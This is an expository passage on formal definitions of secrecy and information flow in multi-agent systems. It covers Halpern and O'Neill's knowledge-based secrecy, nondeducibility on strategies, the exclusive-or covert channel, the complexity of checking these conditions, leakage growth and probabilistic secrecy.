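All these definitions concern overlapping sets of points. Halpern and O'Neill prove that they are equivalent to statements about which facts the observer can know, among facts that depend only on the protected agent. A fact $\varphi$ is *local* to agent $j$ if it has the same truth value at any two points where $j$ has the same local state. Equivalently, $K_j\varphi \vee K_j\neg\varphi$ holds at every point, so $j$ always knows whether $\varphi$ is true. Every local fact is therefore equivalent to $j$'s local state belonging to some fixed set.

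A fact can concern an agent without being local to it. In the example of the encrypted bit, suppose the protected agent holds the bit but cannot see the key, which is in the environment. An observer who sees 1 knows that the bit and the key differ. This fact is not local to the protected agent, because the agent does not know whether it is true. Total secrecy now holds, which is reasonable because the observer still considers both values of the bit possible. If the observer later obtained the key, it would be at a new point with a smaller information set, and total secrecy would fail there.

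Under total secrecy, the observer $i$ never knows a nontrivial fact that is local to the protected agent $j$. That is, $\neg K_i\varphi$ holds at every point for every $j$-local $\varphi$ that is false at some point. (Facts that are true at every point are trivial because every agent knows them.) Total secrecy therefore fails when both agents have clocks. "The time is 5" is local to the protected agent and false at other times, but the observer knows it at time 5. Synchronous secrecy allows this, because it forbids the observer to know a $j$-local fact at time $m$ only if the fact is false at time $m$ in some run.

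Theorem 3.12 gives the general condition. The protected agent $j$ maintains C-secrecy exactly when, under every interpretation and at every point $(r,m)$, the observer $i$ considers possible any $j$-local fact $\varphi$ that is true somewhere in $C(r,m)$. This is written $P_i\varphi$. An interpretation fixes the points at which each basic sentence of the language is true. The theorem must cover all interpretations because a leak could otherwise go unnoticed if the language had no sentence for it.

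To prove this, suppose C-secrecy holds and $\varphi$ is true at a point $(r',m')$ in $C(r,m)$. Then some point that the observer considers possible gives the protected agent the same local state as $(r',m')$. Since $\varphi$ depends only on that state, it is true there too, so $P_i\varphi$ holds. For the converse, let $p$ mean that the protected agent has the local state it has at $(r',m')$. This local fact is true at $(r',m')$, so by assumption the observer considers it possible, which is what C-secrecy requires. The version with $\neg K_i$ follows because an agent fails to know $\varphi$ exactly when it considers $\neg\varphi$ possible, and the negation of a local fact is also local.

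Theorem 3.14 characterizes run-based secrecy using a temporal operator $\Diamond$, where $\Diamond\varphi$ holds at a point if $\varphi$ holds at some time in the same run, whether earlier, now or later. Run-based secrecy holds exactly when $P_i\Diamond\varphi$ holds at every point for every $j$-local $\varphi$ that is true somewhere in the system.

Facts about a whole history are harder to protect. One policy in Biskup and Tadros is that an employee, Jones, must not know that a colleague, Smith, has cancer at any time, past, present or future. They point out that such a fact is generally not local to the agent who holds Smith's record, so policy-based secrecy cannot express it. Run-based secrecy protects it only partly. If the agent holding the record has perfect recall, "there has been no diagnosis so far" is a local fact. Then, if some run goes a given length of time without a diagnosis,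 Jones must consider possible a run that also goes that long without one. But this may be a different run for each length of time, and each of them may contain a diagnosis later on. Jones could therefore know that a diagnosis comes eventually, without ever knowing a local fact about the record.

### Finite observations and infinite traces

Synchronous secrecy differs from the older trace-based definitions in the same way, since it constrains every finite beginning of a history while they constrain the whole history. To compare them, Halpern and O'Neill turn each synchronous trace into a run in which an agent's local state at time $m$ is the list of its own inputs and outputs over the first $m$ steps. Both agents therefore know the time and have perfect recall.

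Separability implies synchronous secrecy. For any traces $\tau$ and $\tau'$, separability guarantees a complete trace that combines the observer's side of $\tau$ with the protected agent's side of $\tau'$. The first $m$ steps of that trace provide the point that synchronous secrecy requires at time $m$. In the same way, generalized noninterference implies synchronous f-secrecy, where $f$ returns the protected agent's inputs so far.

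The converse fails in the system of infinite traces described earlier, which lacks the trace where the observer sees 0 forever and the protected agent always inputs 1. The system does contain every finite beginning of that trace, because its first $m$ steps are also the first $m$ steps of a trace with the same inputs in which the observer sees $m$ 0s and then 1s forever. The system therefore guarantees that if the protected agent always inputs 1, the observer's 0s will eventually end. Nobody can detect a violation of such a guarantee at any given time, because the 1s may still come later. Limit closure rules out guarantees of this kind.

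With limit closure, synchronous secrecy implies separability. For any two traces $\tau$ and $\tau'$, consider the finite beginnings in the system that match $\tau$ on the observer's side and $\tau'$ on the protected agent's side. By synchronous secrecy there is one of every length, so they form an infinite tree in which each step extends a beginning by one tick. Inputs and outputs come from finite sets, so each beginning has only finitely many one-tick extensions, and by König's lemma the tree has an infinite path. This path is a trace whose finite beginnings all belong to the system, so by limit closure the trace does too. It matches $\tau$ on the observer's side and $\tau'$ on the protected agent's side, as separability requires. The corresponding equivalence holds between generalized noninterference and synchronous f-secrecy.

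### Facts about the protected agent that are not local to it

Many trace models have no clock. In these models, a trace is a finite sequence of events and an agent's local state is the sequence of its own events, so the protected agent can act many times without changing what the observer sees. Total secrecy is attainable in such systems. The corresponding trace condition, which Halpern and O'Neill take from Zakinthinos and Lee, is *asynchronous separability*. It requires that every interleaving of the observer's events from one trace with the protected agent's events from another is also a trace of the system. This condition is strictly stronger than total secrecy.

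In the counterexample, the observer can receive one particular output, which we can picture as a bell. The bell rings at most once, and never after the protected agent has given an input. Asynchronous separability fails because the system lacks the interleavings in which an input comes before the bell. But total secrecy holds, because an observer who has heard the bell considers it possible that any number of inputs have followed it. An observer who has not heard it considers it possible that the protected agent has acted, and also that the agent has done nothing and the bell is still to come.

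An observer who has not yet heard the bell knows that if the protected agent has acted, the bell will never ring. Halpern and O'Neill concede that this is in a sense information about the protected agent, although it is not local to that agent and so does not violate secrecy. They ask whether such a leak is a problem and answer, "We have not been able to construct an example where it is." More generally, they say, none of their definitions protects information that cannot be expressed as a local fact. Total secrecy and asynchronous separability do coincide if the system is *closed under interleavings*, meaning that any trace stays possible when its events are reordered, as long as each agent's own events stay in order. The observer can then learn nothing about the relative order of the two agents' events.

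The rule about the bell is harmless by itself, since the observer knows it from the system's design before anything happens. But once the bell has rung, the observer also knows that the protected agent had given no input up to that moment. This is not a breach, because the protected agent cannot hear the bell, so its local state does not determine whether its inputs came before or after. Now suppose that both agents have clocks, the protected agent remembers its inputs, and the bell rings at time 5. Whether there was any input up to time 5 is then a fact about the protected agent's local state. The observer knows there was none, so synchronous secrecy fails if some other run has an input by then. The system therefore maintains secrecy only while nobody can tell when the bell rang, and an analyst who models it without clocks will miss the leak if its users can tell the time.

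## What goes wrong when the parties can act on the system?

Generalized noninterference hides the protected agent's inputs by keeping every sequence of inputs compatible with whatever the observer sees. Wittbold and Johnson's *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* (1990) describes a system that satisfies this condition but still lets the protected agent send the observer any message.

### The exclusive-or channel

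Halpern and O'Neill give a simplified version in which all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. At each step, the system shows the protected agent a bit $y$ that nobody can predict. At the next step, the protected agent enters a bit $h$, and the system shows the observer $y \oplus h$. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. (At the very first step there is no earlier $y$, and the observer sees 0.)

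| Bit shown to the protected agent, $y$ | Protected agent's input, $h$ | Observer's output, $y \oplus h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The observer sees only the last column. Either value there, 0 or 1, is compatible with either input. The same holds for whole traces. Given any observer view and any sequence of protected inputs, we can set each $y$ to the exclusive or of the observer's next output and the protected agent's next input. The result is a trace of the system, so generalized noninterference holds.

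Now suppose the protected agent wants to send a bit $x$. It has already seen $y$ when it has to choose $h$, so it enters $x \oplus y$. The observer then sees

$$y \oplus (x \oplus y) = x.$$

To send a 1, for example, the agent enters 1 if it has just seen a 0, and 0 if it has just seen a 1. One bit gets through without error at each step, so the agent can send a message of any length. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, trace the example to a 1958 paper by Shannon, who showed that a sender with side information about a channel can sometimes send more information through it.

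Hiding the inputs does not protect the message $x$, because the agent's input is $x \oplus y$ and never $x$ itself. The input does stay hidden, since an observer who has received a 1 still cannot tell whether the agent entered 0 or 1. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong (2006), in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, point out that the system never acquires the message, either as an input or as a stored value. The message lies in how the agent's inputs depend on the outputs it has seen.

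Separability rejects this channel, because an observer who sees a 0 can rule out that the protected agent was shown a 0 and then entered a 1. But separability also rejects a variant in which the agent must enter $h$ before it sees $y$. This variant is harmless because the agent cannot adapt its input to $y$, so it cannot control what the observer sees. A good definition should accept the variant and reject the original.

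### Keeping the strategy secret

Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was to protect the rule by which the agent chooses its inputs. A *strategy* $\mathbf{H}$ for the protected agent $j$ is a function from the agent's inputs and outputs so far to its next input. A trace is consistent with $\mathbf{H}$ if every input of the protected agent in it is the one that $\mathbf{H}$ prescribes. In Halpern and O'Neill's version, a system $\Sigma$ satisfies *nondeducibility on strategies* if, for every trace $\tau$ in $\Sigma$ and every strategy $\mathbf{H}$ consistent with some trace in $\Sigma$,

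$$\exists \tau' \in \Sigma: \quad \tau'|_i = \tau|_i \;\text{ and }\; \tau' \text{ is consistent with } \mathbf{H}.$$

*The complexity of synchronous notions of information flow security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2016) restates the condition for its own model, where the set of views the observer might have must be the same whichever strategy the protected agent follows.

The exclusive-or channel fails this test. If the strategy is to enter $1 \oplus y$ every time, the observer sees only 1s after the first step, so a trace in which the observer sees a later 0 has no counterpart. The harmless variant passes because the agent chooses each $h$ without knowing the $y$ that will mask it, so both outputs remain possible under any strategy.

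Nondeducibility on strategies lies between the two older conditions in strength. It implies generalized noninterference, because a fixed list of inputs is a strategy that ignores all outputs. Separability implies it, because separability lets us combine any of the observer's views with the protected agent's whole side of a trace that follows $\mathbf{H}$. The channel and its variant show that neither converse holds.

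Halpern and O'Neill blame the assumption that inputs and outputs capture everything relevant about the protected agent's state, rather than generalized noninterference itself. An agent that is about to send a message already holds it before entering any input, but a local state made up only of past inputs and outputs cannot record it. They therefore add the agent's strategy to its local state. If $f_{strat}$ is the information function that returns this strategy, nondeducibility on strategies is synchronous $f_{strat}$-secrecy, which means that the observer may know the time but must always consider every strategy possible. An agent whose strategy depends on its message then cannot communicate the message, because the observer can never rule out the strategy that goes with a different one.

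This diagnosis is convincing, so the knowledge-based definition needs no additions. But it also makes the definition depend more on how the analyst models the system. The definition accounts only for what the analyst has put into the local state, and for years analysts left out the strategy.

### The same flaw in programs

Most earlier security conditions for programs assumed that a program receives all its inputs before it starts and delivers its outputs when it ends. Web servers and programs with graphical interfaces do not work like this, because they exchange inputs and outputs with their users throughout. O'Neill and colleagues show that such programs can contain the exclusive-or channel. Their example, a faulty attempt to mask a secret with a random key, repeats four steps forever (with the letters changed here to match the table):

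```
y := 0 or 1, unpredictably
output y to the protected agent
input h from the protected agent
output y xor (h mod 2) to the observer
```

Clark and Hunt compare this program with a harmless variant that swaps the second and third steps. The order of these two steps determines whether the protected agent can send messages.

O'Neill and colleagues propose a condition in which each user has a strategy that chooses the next input based on the events so far on that user's own channel. The program's initial variable values and the observer's strategy stay fixed. The program is secure if every sequence of events the observer might see under one strategy of the protected agent could also occur under every other strategy of that agent. They describe this as an instance of Halpern and O'Neill's definitions of secrecy.

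Under this condition, a program may print the initial value of a variable to the observer, because the protected agent had no control over that value. But a program can leak information by looping forever on some inputs. Suppose it reads a number from the protected agent, loops forever if the number is 0, and otherwise prints 1 to the observer. An observer who sees the 1 knows that the agent did not enter 0, so the program is insecure.

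Cassez and colleagues note that hiding inputs and hiding strategies are equivalent in some asynchronous models, where an agent may not know how many actions the other has performed. But the absence of a clock does not by itself make them equivalent. The users in O'Neill and colleagues' model cannot observe the time, yet the four-step program still leaks because it waits for an input before each output to the observer.

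Programs that leave choices open have the same weakness as sets of traces, because an implementation may make those choices in a way that leaks information. For example, if a program reads a bit from the protected agent and then prints either 0 or 1 to the observer, an implementation could print the bit it just read. To guard against such leaks, O'Neill and colleagues represent the choices as lists of 0s and 1s fixed before the program starts, and require the program to be secure for every possible list.

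Clark and Hunt object that this stronger condition can no longer distinguish the faulty program from its harmless variant. Once a list fixes $y$ at 0, for instance, the observer's output equals the protected agent's input in both programs, so both fail. Clark and Hunt want to separate choices that a specification leaves open from choices that a program uses as deliberate noise. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the lists also cannot represent a choice that depends on the runtime values of variables. The condition can therefore accept the program that prints 0 or 1, even though an implementation that copies the protected bit would leak it.

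O'Neill and colleagues handle deliberate noise with a separate condition that uses probabilities. If $y$ is a fair coin toss, the four-step program fails this condition, but it passes once the line that shows $y$ to the protected agent is removed.

No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it meets these conditions, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. An analyst can still use a stricter test that never accepts an insecure program. O'Neill and colleagues adapt a type system that Volpano, Smith and Irvine designed for programs that take all their inputs at the start. Its rules label each variable as protected or public and check every command against the labels. Any program that obeys the rules satisfies the strategy-based conditions, including the probabilistic one, even though the rules do not involve strategies.

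### When fixed inputs are enough

Reasoning about every possible strategy is laborious, but Clark and Hunt show that deterministic programs don't require it. If changing the protected agent's list of inputs never affects what the observer sees, then changing the agent's strategy never does either.

The proof starts from a leak, in which two strategies of the protected agent lead to different observations. Clark and Hunt first show that if any strategies reveal a leak, then some strategies without random choices reveal it too. When such a strategy is used with a deterministic program, only one course of events is possible, so we can write down the inputs the strategy supplies and give the program the same list in advance. The program behaves exactly as before, so the two lists of inputs reveal the leak as well as the two strategies did. A user who knows everything relevant about a deterministic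 program can calculate its outputs beforehand and gains nothing by waiting to see them.

This argument fails for the exclusive-or channel because the agent cannot write down $x \oplus y$ before the system has chosen $y$. The theorem requires only the program to be deterministic, so the users may choose at random. They may also react to what they see on less secret channels, which O'Neill and colleagues' strategies do not allow.

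### Signalling, being tricked and probing

According to Cassez and colleagues, hiding the inputs is appropriate when we can trust the protected agent not to signal. Strategies matter when the agent might contain a Trojan horse, a hostile program planted on the protected side to pass secrets out.

Clark and Hunt show that good intentions are not always enough, with an example they credit to David Sands. Alice gives a website her credit card number, which we can simplify to one bit $x$. The site picks a random bit $k$ and shows her $k \oplus x$ as a "special offer" code to enter later for a discount. When she enters the code, the site combines it with $k$ again and sends the result to Bob, who receives

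$$k \oplus (k \oplus x) = x.$$

Bob's output is compatible with every pair of inputs that Alice could have entered, so a proof that the site hides her inputs would be correct. But if she uses the code as intended, she unknowingly follows a strategy that gives Bob her card number. The site fails nondeducibility on strategies because that definition covers every strategy, whatever the reason for following it.

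An observer can also extract information by choosing its own inputs, even if the protected agent does nothing. Someone who never types at a login screen learns nothing about the password, but each reply to a guess rules out at least one password. Halpern and O'Neill call password checking the canonical case of a system that has to release some information.

Unlike signalling, probing does not require a new definition, because nondeducibility already applies to every view the observer could have, and a view includes the observer's own inputs. As long as the system contains runs for every input the observer might try, a successful probe produces a view from which the observer can rule something out. The observer learns nothing more from knowing its own strategy, because its view already records the inputs it gave.

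An observer can learn more if it knows the protected agent's strategy. Suppose an observer of the exclusive-or channel sees a 1. If the observer knows of no scheme, it cannot tell what message the agent had in mind, if any. If it knows that the agent always enters its message combined with $y$, it can tell that the message was 1. Two parties who plan to cheat can agree on such a scheme beforehand, so leaving strategies out of the definition means assuming that they have not.

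### What it costs to check

Cassez and colleagues work out how hard it is to check a finite system automatically when both agents know the time. They compare three conditions. The first is nondeducibility on inputs, which amounts to generalized noninterference over finite histories. The second is nondeducibility on strategies. The third is an *unwinding* condition, their version of McCullough's restrictiveness, which compares states one step at a time. It requires a symmetric relation $\sim$ between the states of the system such that

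- the initial state is related to itself;
- related states look the same to the observer;
- if $s \sim t$, then for any two actions $a_1, a_2$ of the protected agent and any action $b$ of the observer, every state that can follow $s$ under $(a_1, b)$ is related to some state that can follow $t$ under $(a_2, b)$.

| Condition | Cost of checking a finite system |
|---|---|
| Nondeducibility on inputs | PSPACE-complete |
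| Nondeducibility on strategies | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unwinding condition | Polynomial time |

A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class.

The proofs in the paper's 2014 preprint explain the gap. To show that a system fails to hide inputs, we need to find an observer view and a sequence of protected inputs that cannot occur together. We can search for them step by step, tracking the set of states the system could be in if both had occurred so far. If this set becomes empty, we have found a leak. A system with 20 states has about a million such sets, but storing one takes only 20 bits.

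To show that a system fails to hide strategies, we need to find a strategy that rules out a view the observer could otherwise have. A strategy may depend on what the protected agent sees, so the search has to track many sets of states at once, one for each situation the agent might be in. With 20 states, storing such a collection can take about a million bits. No algorithm can avoid exponential memory in general, because any algorithm for this check could also decide who wins a certain board game in which one player cannot see all of the other's moves, and deciding that requires exponential memory.

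The unwinding condition is easy to check because it concerns only one step at a time. It implies nondeducibility on strategies, which implies nondeducibility on inputs. But some secure systems fail it. In one of the paper's examples, the observer at first sees only 0s, and from then on sees either 0s forever or 1s forever. The system settles which it will be immediately if the protected agent's first input is 1, and one step later if it is 0. The observer could see the same sequences in either case, so the protected agent has no strategy for sending a message. The unwinding condition still fails, because a state in which the outcome is undecided matches neither of the states in which it is settled.

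These results matter most for leaks through timing. Cassez and colleagues give the practical example of a processor that runs two programs at once and makes them share a hardware unit. One program can then pass information to the other through how long operations take, and definitions without clocks do not rule this out.

### How fast a leak can grow

A check that returns only "secure" or "insecure" does not distinguish a system that leaks its whole memory from one that leaks a single bit. To measure how much a system leaks, researchers usually model it as a channel whose input is the secret and whose output is the observation. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), this model is not valid when secrets and observations alternate, because later secrets may then depend on earlier observations. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, makes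 the channel model usable for such systems by taking whole strategies as the inputs. Each party's strategy is in place before the interaction starts, however many rounds follow.

Mestel measures leakage by how much the observation improves the observer's chance of guessing the protected agent's strategy. In a deterministic system, each observer strategy has a number of different views it could lead to after $n$ steps, as the protected agent's strategy varies. The maximum leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such number over all observer strategies. The measure therefore takes into account the observer's power to probe, and Mestel proves that choosing probes at random gives the observer no advantage.

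In a deterministic system with finitely many states, the leakage either grows in proportion to $n$ or grows no faster than $\log n$. In the second case, it is approximately $k \log n$ for some whole number $k$, and if $k$ is 0, the leakage stays bounded. A polynomial-time algorithm can determine which case applies and calculate $k$.

A relay that passes on one bit from the protected agent at each step is an example of linear growth, since the observer receives 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps. Mestel's example of logarithmic growth is a scheduler for a shared resource. The observer has priority at first. The protected agent can take over the resource once, for as long as it likes, and then priority returns to the observer permanently. The protected agent can signal only through when it starts and stops. Over 1,000 steps, it can choose these two times in about half a million ways, which amounts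 to roughly 19 bits.

Roughly speaking, the number of possible views must grow either exponentially or polynomially because the system has finitely many states. If the system can keep returning to a state where the protected agent has a choice that the observer will notice, the growth is exponential. Otherwise the agent can only choose when to make a limited number of irreversible changes, and the growth is polynomial.

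Mestel suggests treating linear leakage as dangerous and logarithmic leakage as safe, because linear leakage gives someone guessing a cryptographic key an exponential speed-up, while logarithmic leakage gives at most a polynomial one. This is reasonable for long keys, but Mestel concedes that it does not suit every situation. For example, the scheduler's 19 bits would be more than enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, which takes about 13 bits.

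The theorem also covers systems with unpredictable choices if we assume the worst case, in which the protected agent controls those choices. Under that assumption, the harmless variant of the exclusive-or channel looks as bad as the original, because an agent that controlled $y$ could determine the observer's output in both. It is often more realistic to assume that the choices do not depend on the secret. Mestel conjectures that leakage still follows one of two patterns in that case, but leaves open both this question and how leakage grows in systems that choose with known probabilities.

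## When does a secret leak although the observer can rule nothing out?

Most of the conditions described so far are *possibilistic*, which means they require only that the observer can rule nothing out. Halpern and O'Neill give an example that shows how weak this requirement can be. At time 1, the protected agent types one of 100 words, picked at random. At time 2, the system usually shows the observer the same word. But with probability 0.01 a cosmic ray strikes, and the system instead shows a word picked at random from the same 100. The protected agent never finds out what the observer saw.

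The system has 10,100 runs. No ray strikes in 100 of them. A ray strikes in the other 10,000, which include one run for each pair of typed and displayed words. Any typed word can occur with any displayed word, so possibilistic synchronous secrecy holds.

Suppose the observer sees "apple". The run in which the agent typed "apple" and no ray struck has probability 0.99/100 = 0.0099. Each run with a ray has probability 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001. A hundred of these display "apple", and in one of the hundred the agent also typed it. The total probability of seeing "apple" is therefore 0.01, and

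$$\Pr(\text{typed apple} \mid \text{sees apple}) = \frac{0.0099 + 0.000001}{0.01} = 0.9901.$$

Before looking at the screen, the observer gave "apple" a probability of 0.01. The probability of each of the other 99 words has now fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001, but not to zero. An observer who always guesses the displayed word will be right about 99 times in 100, but will never know the word in the sense of having ruled out the others.

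### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon had already set a stricter standard for ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if seeing the coded message leaves the probability of every possible message where it was. In the notation of lecture notes from Boston University, for every message $g$ and every coded message $c$,

$$\Pr[m = g \mid \mathrm{Enc}_k(m) = c] = \Pr[m = g],$$

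where $k$ is a random key. This has to hold whatever the probabilities of the messages were beforehand. The notes also give a version that does not mention those probabilities, in which every message produces a given coded message with the same probability. By Bayes' rule the two versions are equivalent.

In the earlier example of the encrypted bit, the observer sees 0 if the bit equals the key and 1 if they differ. If the key is a fair coin toss, the observer sees 0 half the time whatever the bit's value, so secrecy is perfect. If the key is 0 nine times out of ten, the observer still cannot rule out either value, but secrecy is no longer perfect. If both values were equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees 0 can now be 90 per cent confident that the bit is 0.

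Halpern and O'Neill extend Shannon's standard to agents who interact over time. Let $\mu_{r,m,i}$ be the probabilities that the observer $i$ assigns at the point $(r,m)$ to sets of points in its information set. The protected agent $j$ maintains *probabilistic synchronous secrecy* if, for all runs $r$, $r'$ and $r''$ and every time $m$,

$$\mu_{r,m,i}\big(\mathcal{K}_j(r'',m) \cap \mathcal{K}_i(r,m)\big) = \mu_{r',m,i}\big(\mathcal{K}_j(r'',m) \cap \mathcal{K}_i(r',m)\big).$$

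Here $r$ and $r'$ stand for two things the observer might have seen by time $m$, and $r''$ specifies a local state of the protected agent. The observer must assign that state the same probability whichever of the two things it saw. The cosmic-ray system violates this condition because the state of having typed "apple" has probability 0.9901 if the observer sees "apple" and 0.0001 if it sees anything else.

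Secrecy does not require the protected agent's states to be equally likely. For example, the observer may know that the agent types "apple" half the time, as long as nothing the observer sees changes that probability.

Probabilistic secrecy, like possibilistic secrecy, has an equivalent statement about facts. For each fact $\varphi$ local to the protected agent and each time $m$, the observer's probability for $\varphi$ must be the same number $\sigma_m$ in every run. The possibilistic version only requires that this probability stay below 1 for facts that could have been false.

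If the observer always gives the actual point a positive probability, the probabilistic condition implies the possibilistic one. Any state that the protected agent can have at time $m$ occurs in some run, and the observer gives it a positive probability in that run. Under the probabilistic condition, the observer must give it the same probability in every other run, so it cannot rule the state out in any of them.

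### From probabilities of runs to probabilities at points

It is usually easier to find the probabilities of whole runs than those of points. If a system follows probabilistic rules, we can multiply the probabilities of the successive steps. With a single probability measure $\mu$ on runs, *run-based probabilistic secrecy* requires that for all points $(r,m)$, $(r',m')$ and $(r'',m'')$,

$$\mu\big(\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{K}_j(r'',m'')) \mid \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{K}_i(r,m))\big) = \mu\big(\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{K}_j(r'',m'')) \mid \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{K}_i(r',m'))\big).$$

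The probability that the protected agent is in a given state at some time during the run must not depend on what the observer has seen.

To connect the two kinds of probability, Halpern and O'Neill use a construction by Halpern and Mark Tuttle. The observer's information set at $(r,m)$, written $\mathcal{K}_i(r,m)$, is a set of points, but $\mu$ applies to sets of runs. The construction therefore conditions $\mu$ on $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{K}_i(r,m))$, the set of runs that pass through the information set. For any set $S$ of these runs, the points of the information set that lie on runs in $S$ receive the probability $\mu(S \mid \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{K}_i(r,m)))$. The calculation for "apple" followed these steps, with 101 runs passing through the observer's information set.

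If the observer has a clock, each run passes through an information set at most once, so every point gets its run's share of the probability. Without a clock, a run can pass through the same information set at several times, and the construction then assigns a probability to those points together but not to each one. For example, if the protected agent presses a button halfway through a run and the observer notices no change, the observer has no probability for whether the button has been pressed yet. Because these probabilities are missing, *probabilistic total secrecy*, which compares points at all times, is usually unattainable even in systems without clocks, where its possibilistic counterpart can hold.

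In synchronous systems where both agents have perfect recall, the synchronous and run-based conditions are equivalent, as they were without probabilities. If the protected agent forgets, both conditions can miss a leak. Halpern and O'Neill give an example with four equally likely runs, pictured here with coloured cards. The protected agent holds a red or blue card in the morning and another in the afternoon, by which time it has forgotten the first card's colour. The observer learns at the start whether the two colours will match.

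Whether the observer learns that the colours match or that they differ, each colour still has probability 1/2 in the morning and 1/2 in the afternoon, so both conditions hold. But the observer knows something about the pair of cards that it should not. The statement "it is morning and the card is red, or it is afternoon and the card is blue" is certain to be true at some time during the day if the colours match, but has only a 1/2 probability of being true at some time if they differ. If the protected agent had perfect recall, its afternoon state would contain both colours, and the leak would violate both conditions.

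### When secrecy is symmetric

Possibilistic secrecy between whole local states is always symmetric, but probabilistic secrecy needs the *common prior assumption* to be symmetric. Under this assumption, which economists often make, both agents' probabilities come from one shared distribution, which each agent conditions on its own information. If the two agents' probabilities were unrelated, secrecy in one direction would imply nothing about secrecy in the other.

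Here the agents share a common prior and have clocks. The observer's information sets at time $m$ divide all the points at that time into non-overlapping groups. If a state of the protected agent has the same probability in every group, it also has that probability overall. The state is therefore statistically independent of what the observer has seen, and vice versa.

For run-based secrecy, the same argument works if the system is synchronous or both agents have perfect recall. Otherwise, a run can pass through several of the observer's information sets, so the corresponding groups of runs overlap. Halpern and O'Neill add probabilities to a system of three runs to show that symmetry can then fail.

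| Probability of the run | Observer's local states | Protected agent's local states |
|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | $X$ | $A$ |
| 1/5 | $X$, then $Y$ | $B$, then $A$ |
| 2/5 | $Y$ | $A$ |

State $A$ occurs in every run. State $B$ has probability 1/3 given $X$ and 1/3 given $Y$, so the protected agent keeps its secrets from the observer. But $X$ has probability 3/5 given $A$ and probability 1 given $B$, so the observer does not keep its secrets from the protected agent.

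### When the secret has no known probability

The cosmic-ray calculation assumed that every word was equally likely. If people are typing real words, the probabilities depend on who is typing and about what, and the analyst may not know them. The analyst may also not know how likely an attacker is to choose each method. Halpern and O'Neill handle such cases with *adversarial systems*, in which each run begins with a choice that has no assigned probability, and everything after that choice has one. In the cosmic-ray system, the typed word can be the initial choice. The system then has one distribution for each word $x$, under which the observer sees $x$ with probability 0.9901 and each other word with probability 0.0001.

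Alternatively, the initial choice can be a type of speaker, such as a teenager or an adult, with a separate distribution over words for each type. The analyst then has to know how each type speaks, but not which type is more common.

One way to define secrecy here is to require it for every prior, that is, for every way of assigning probabilities to the initial choices. There is a simpler test, which uses the statistical notion of *evidence*. Suppose someone hands you a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and it lands heads 1,000 times in a row. A double-headed coin does this with probability 1, and a fair coin with probability $1/2^{1000}$. This is very strong evidence that the coin is double-headed. But it does not settle how likely that is, because if the prior probability of a double-headed coin was $\alpha$, the probability after the tosses is

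$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)/2^{1000}}.$$

If $\alpha$ was itself $1/2^{1000}$, this is only about one half.

The observer *obtains no evidence* for the initial choice if each thing it might see has the same probability under all the initial choices. In symbols, let $D$ and $D'$ be the sets of runs that start with two different choices, with distributions $\mu_D$ and $\mu_{D'}$. If the observer has made a choice of its own, $D$ and $D'$ must agree on it. Let $E$ be the set of runs that the observer considers possible at some point compatible with that choice. For every such $E$,

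$$\mu_D(E) = \mu_{D'}(E).$$

The cosmic-ray system fails this test badly. The observer is 9,901 times as likely to see "apple" when the agent typed it as when the agent typed some other word. Even if the prior probability that the agent typed "apple" was one in a million, seeing the word on the screen raises that probability to about one in a hundred.

Suppose the system is synchronous or the observer has perfect recall. Halpern and O'Neill prove that the observer then obtains no evidence exactly when the others' initial choices stay secret under every prior that makes the observer's own choice independent of everyone else's (Theorem 4.13). Without this independence, the observer could learn about the others just by making its choice. The proof relies mainly on Bayes' rule. If an observation is equally probable under every choice, its probability cancels out and the prior does not change.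 If it is more probable under one choice than under another, any prior that gives both choices a positive probability will change.

The theorem generalizes the equivalence between the two versions of perfect secrecy. It also covers a database problem that Chor, Goldreich and colleagues posed, in which a user wants to look up an item without the query revealing which one. Each possible item is an initial choice, and privacy requires that the queries provide no evidence about which choice the user made.

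### Strategies with probabilities

Nondeducibility on strategies stops the observer from ruling out any strategy, but a protected agent can still signal by making some observations more likely. In the harmless variant of the exclusive-or channel, the agent has to enter its bit $h$ before the system picks the masking bit $y$. Suppose $y$ is 0 nine times out of ten. Any finite series of outputs is still possible under every strategy, so the observer can rule nothing out. But if the agent enters the same bit 25 times, an observer who takes the most common output to be that bit will be wrong about once in six million attempts.

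A definition from Gray and Syverson, in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, excludes this. They set out a logic for time, probability and knowledge, based on the Halpern–Tuttle construction. Strategies in their model may be random. Let $\mathbf{H}$ be the protected agent's strategy, $\mathbf{L}$ the observer's, and $\mathbf{O}$ the fixed rule by which the system produces outputs. After a history $\tau$, the probability that the observer enters $a$, the protected agent enters $b$ and the system outputs the pair $c$ is

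$$\mathbf{L}(a \mid \tau|_i)\cdot \mathbf{H}(b \mid \tau|_j)\cdot \mathbf{O}(c \mid \tau).$$

Each agent's choice depends only on its own side of the history, and the three choices at each step are independent. Multiplying over the steps gives a distribution $\mu_{\mathbf{L},\mathbf{H},\mathbf{O}}$ on runs. *Probabilistic noninterference* requires that for every observer strategy $\mathbf{L}$, any two strategies $\mathbf{H}$ and $\mathbf{H}'$ of the protected agent, and every point at which the observer is using $\mathbf{L}$,

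$$\mu_{\mathbf{L},\mathbf{H},\mathbf{O}}(\mathcal{K}_i(r,m)) = \mu_{\mathbf{L},\mathbf{H}',\mathbf{O}}(\mathcal{K}_i(r,m)).$$

The channel with the biased mask leaks information about the agent's strategy, because an observer is nine times as likely to see a 0 at the first step when the agent always enters 0 as when it always enters 1. With a fair mask, each output has probability 1/2 under either strategy.

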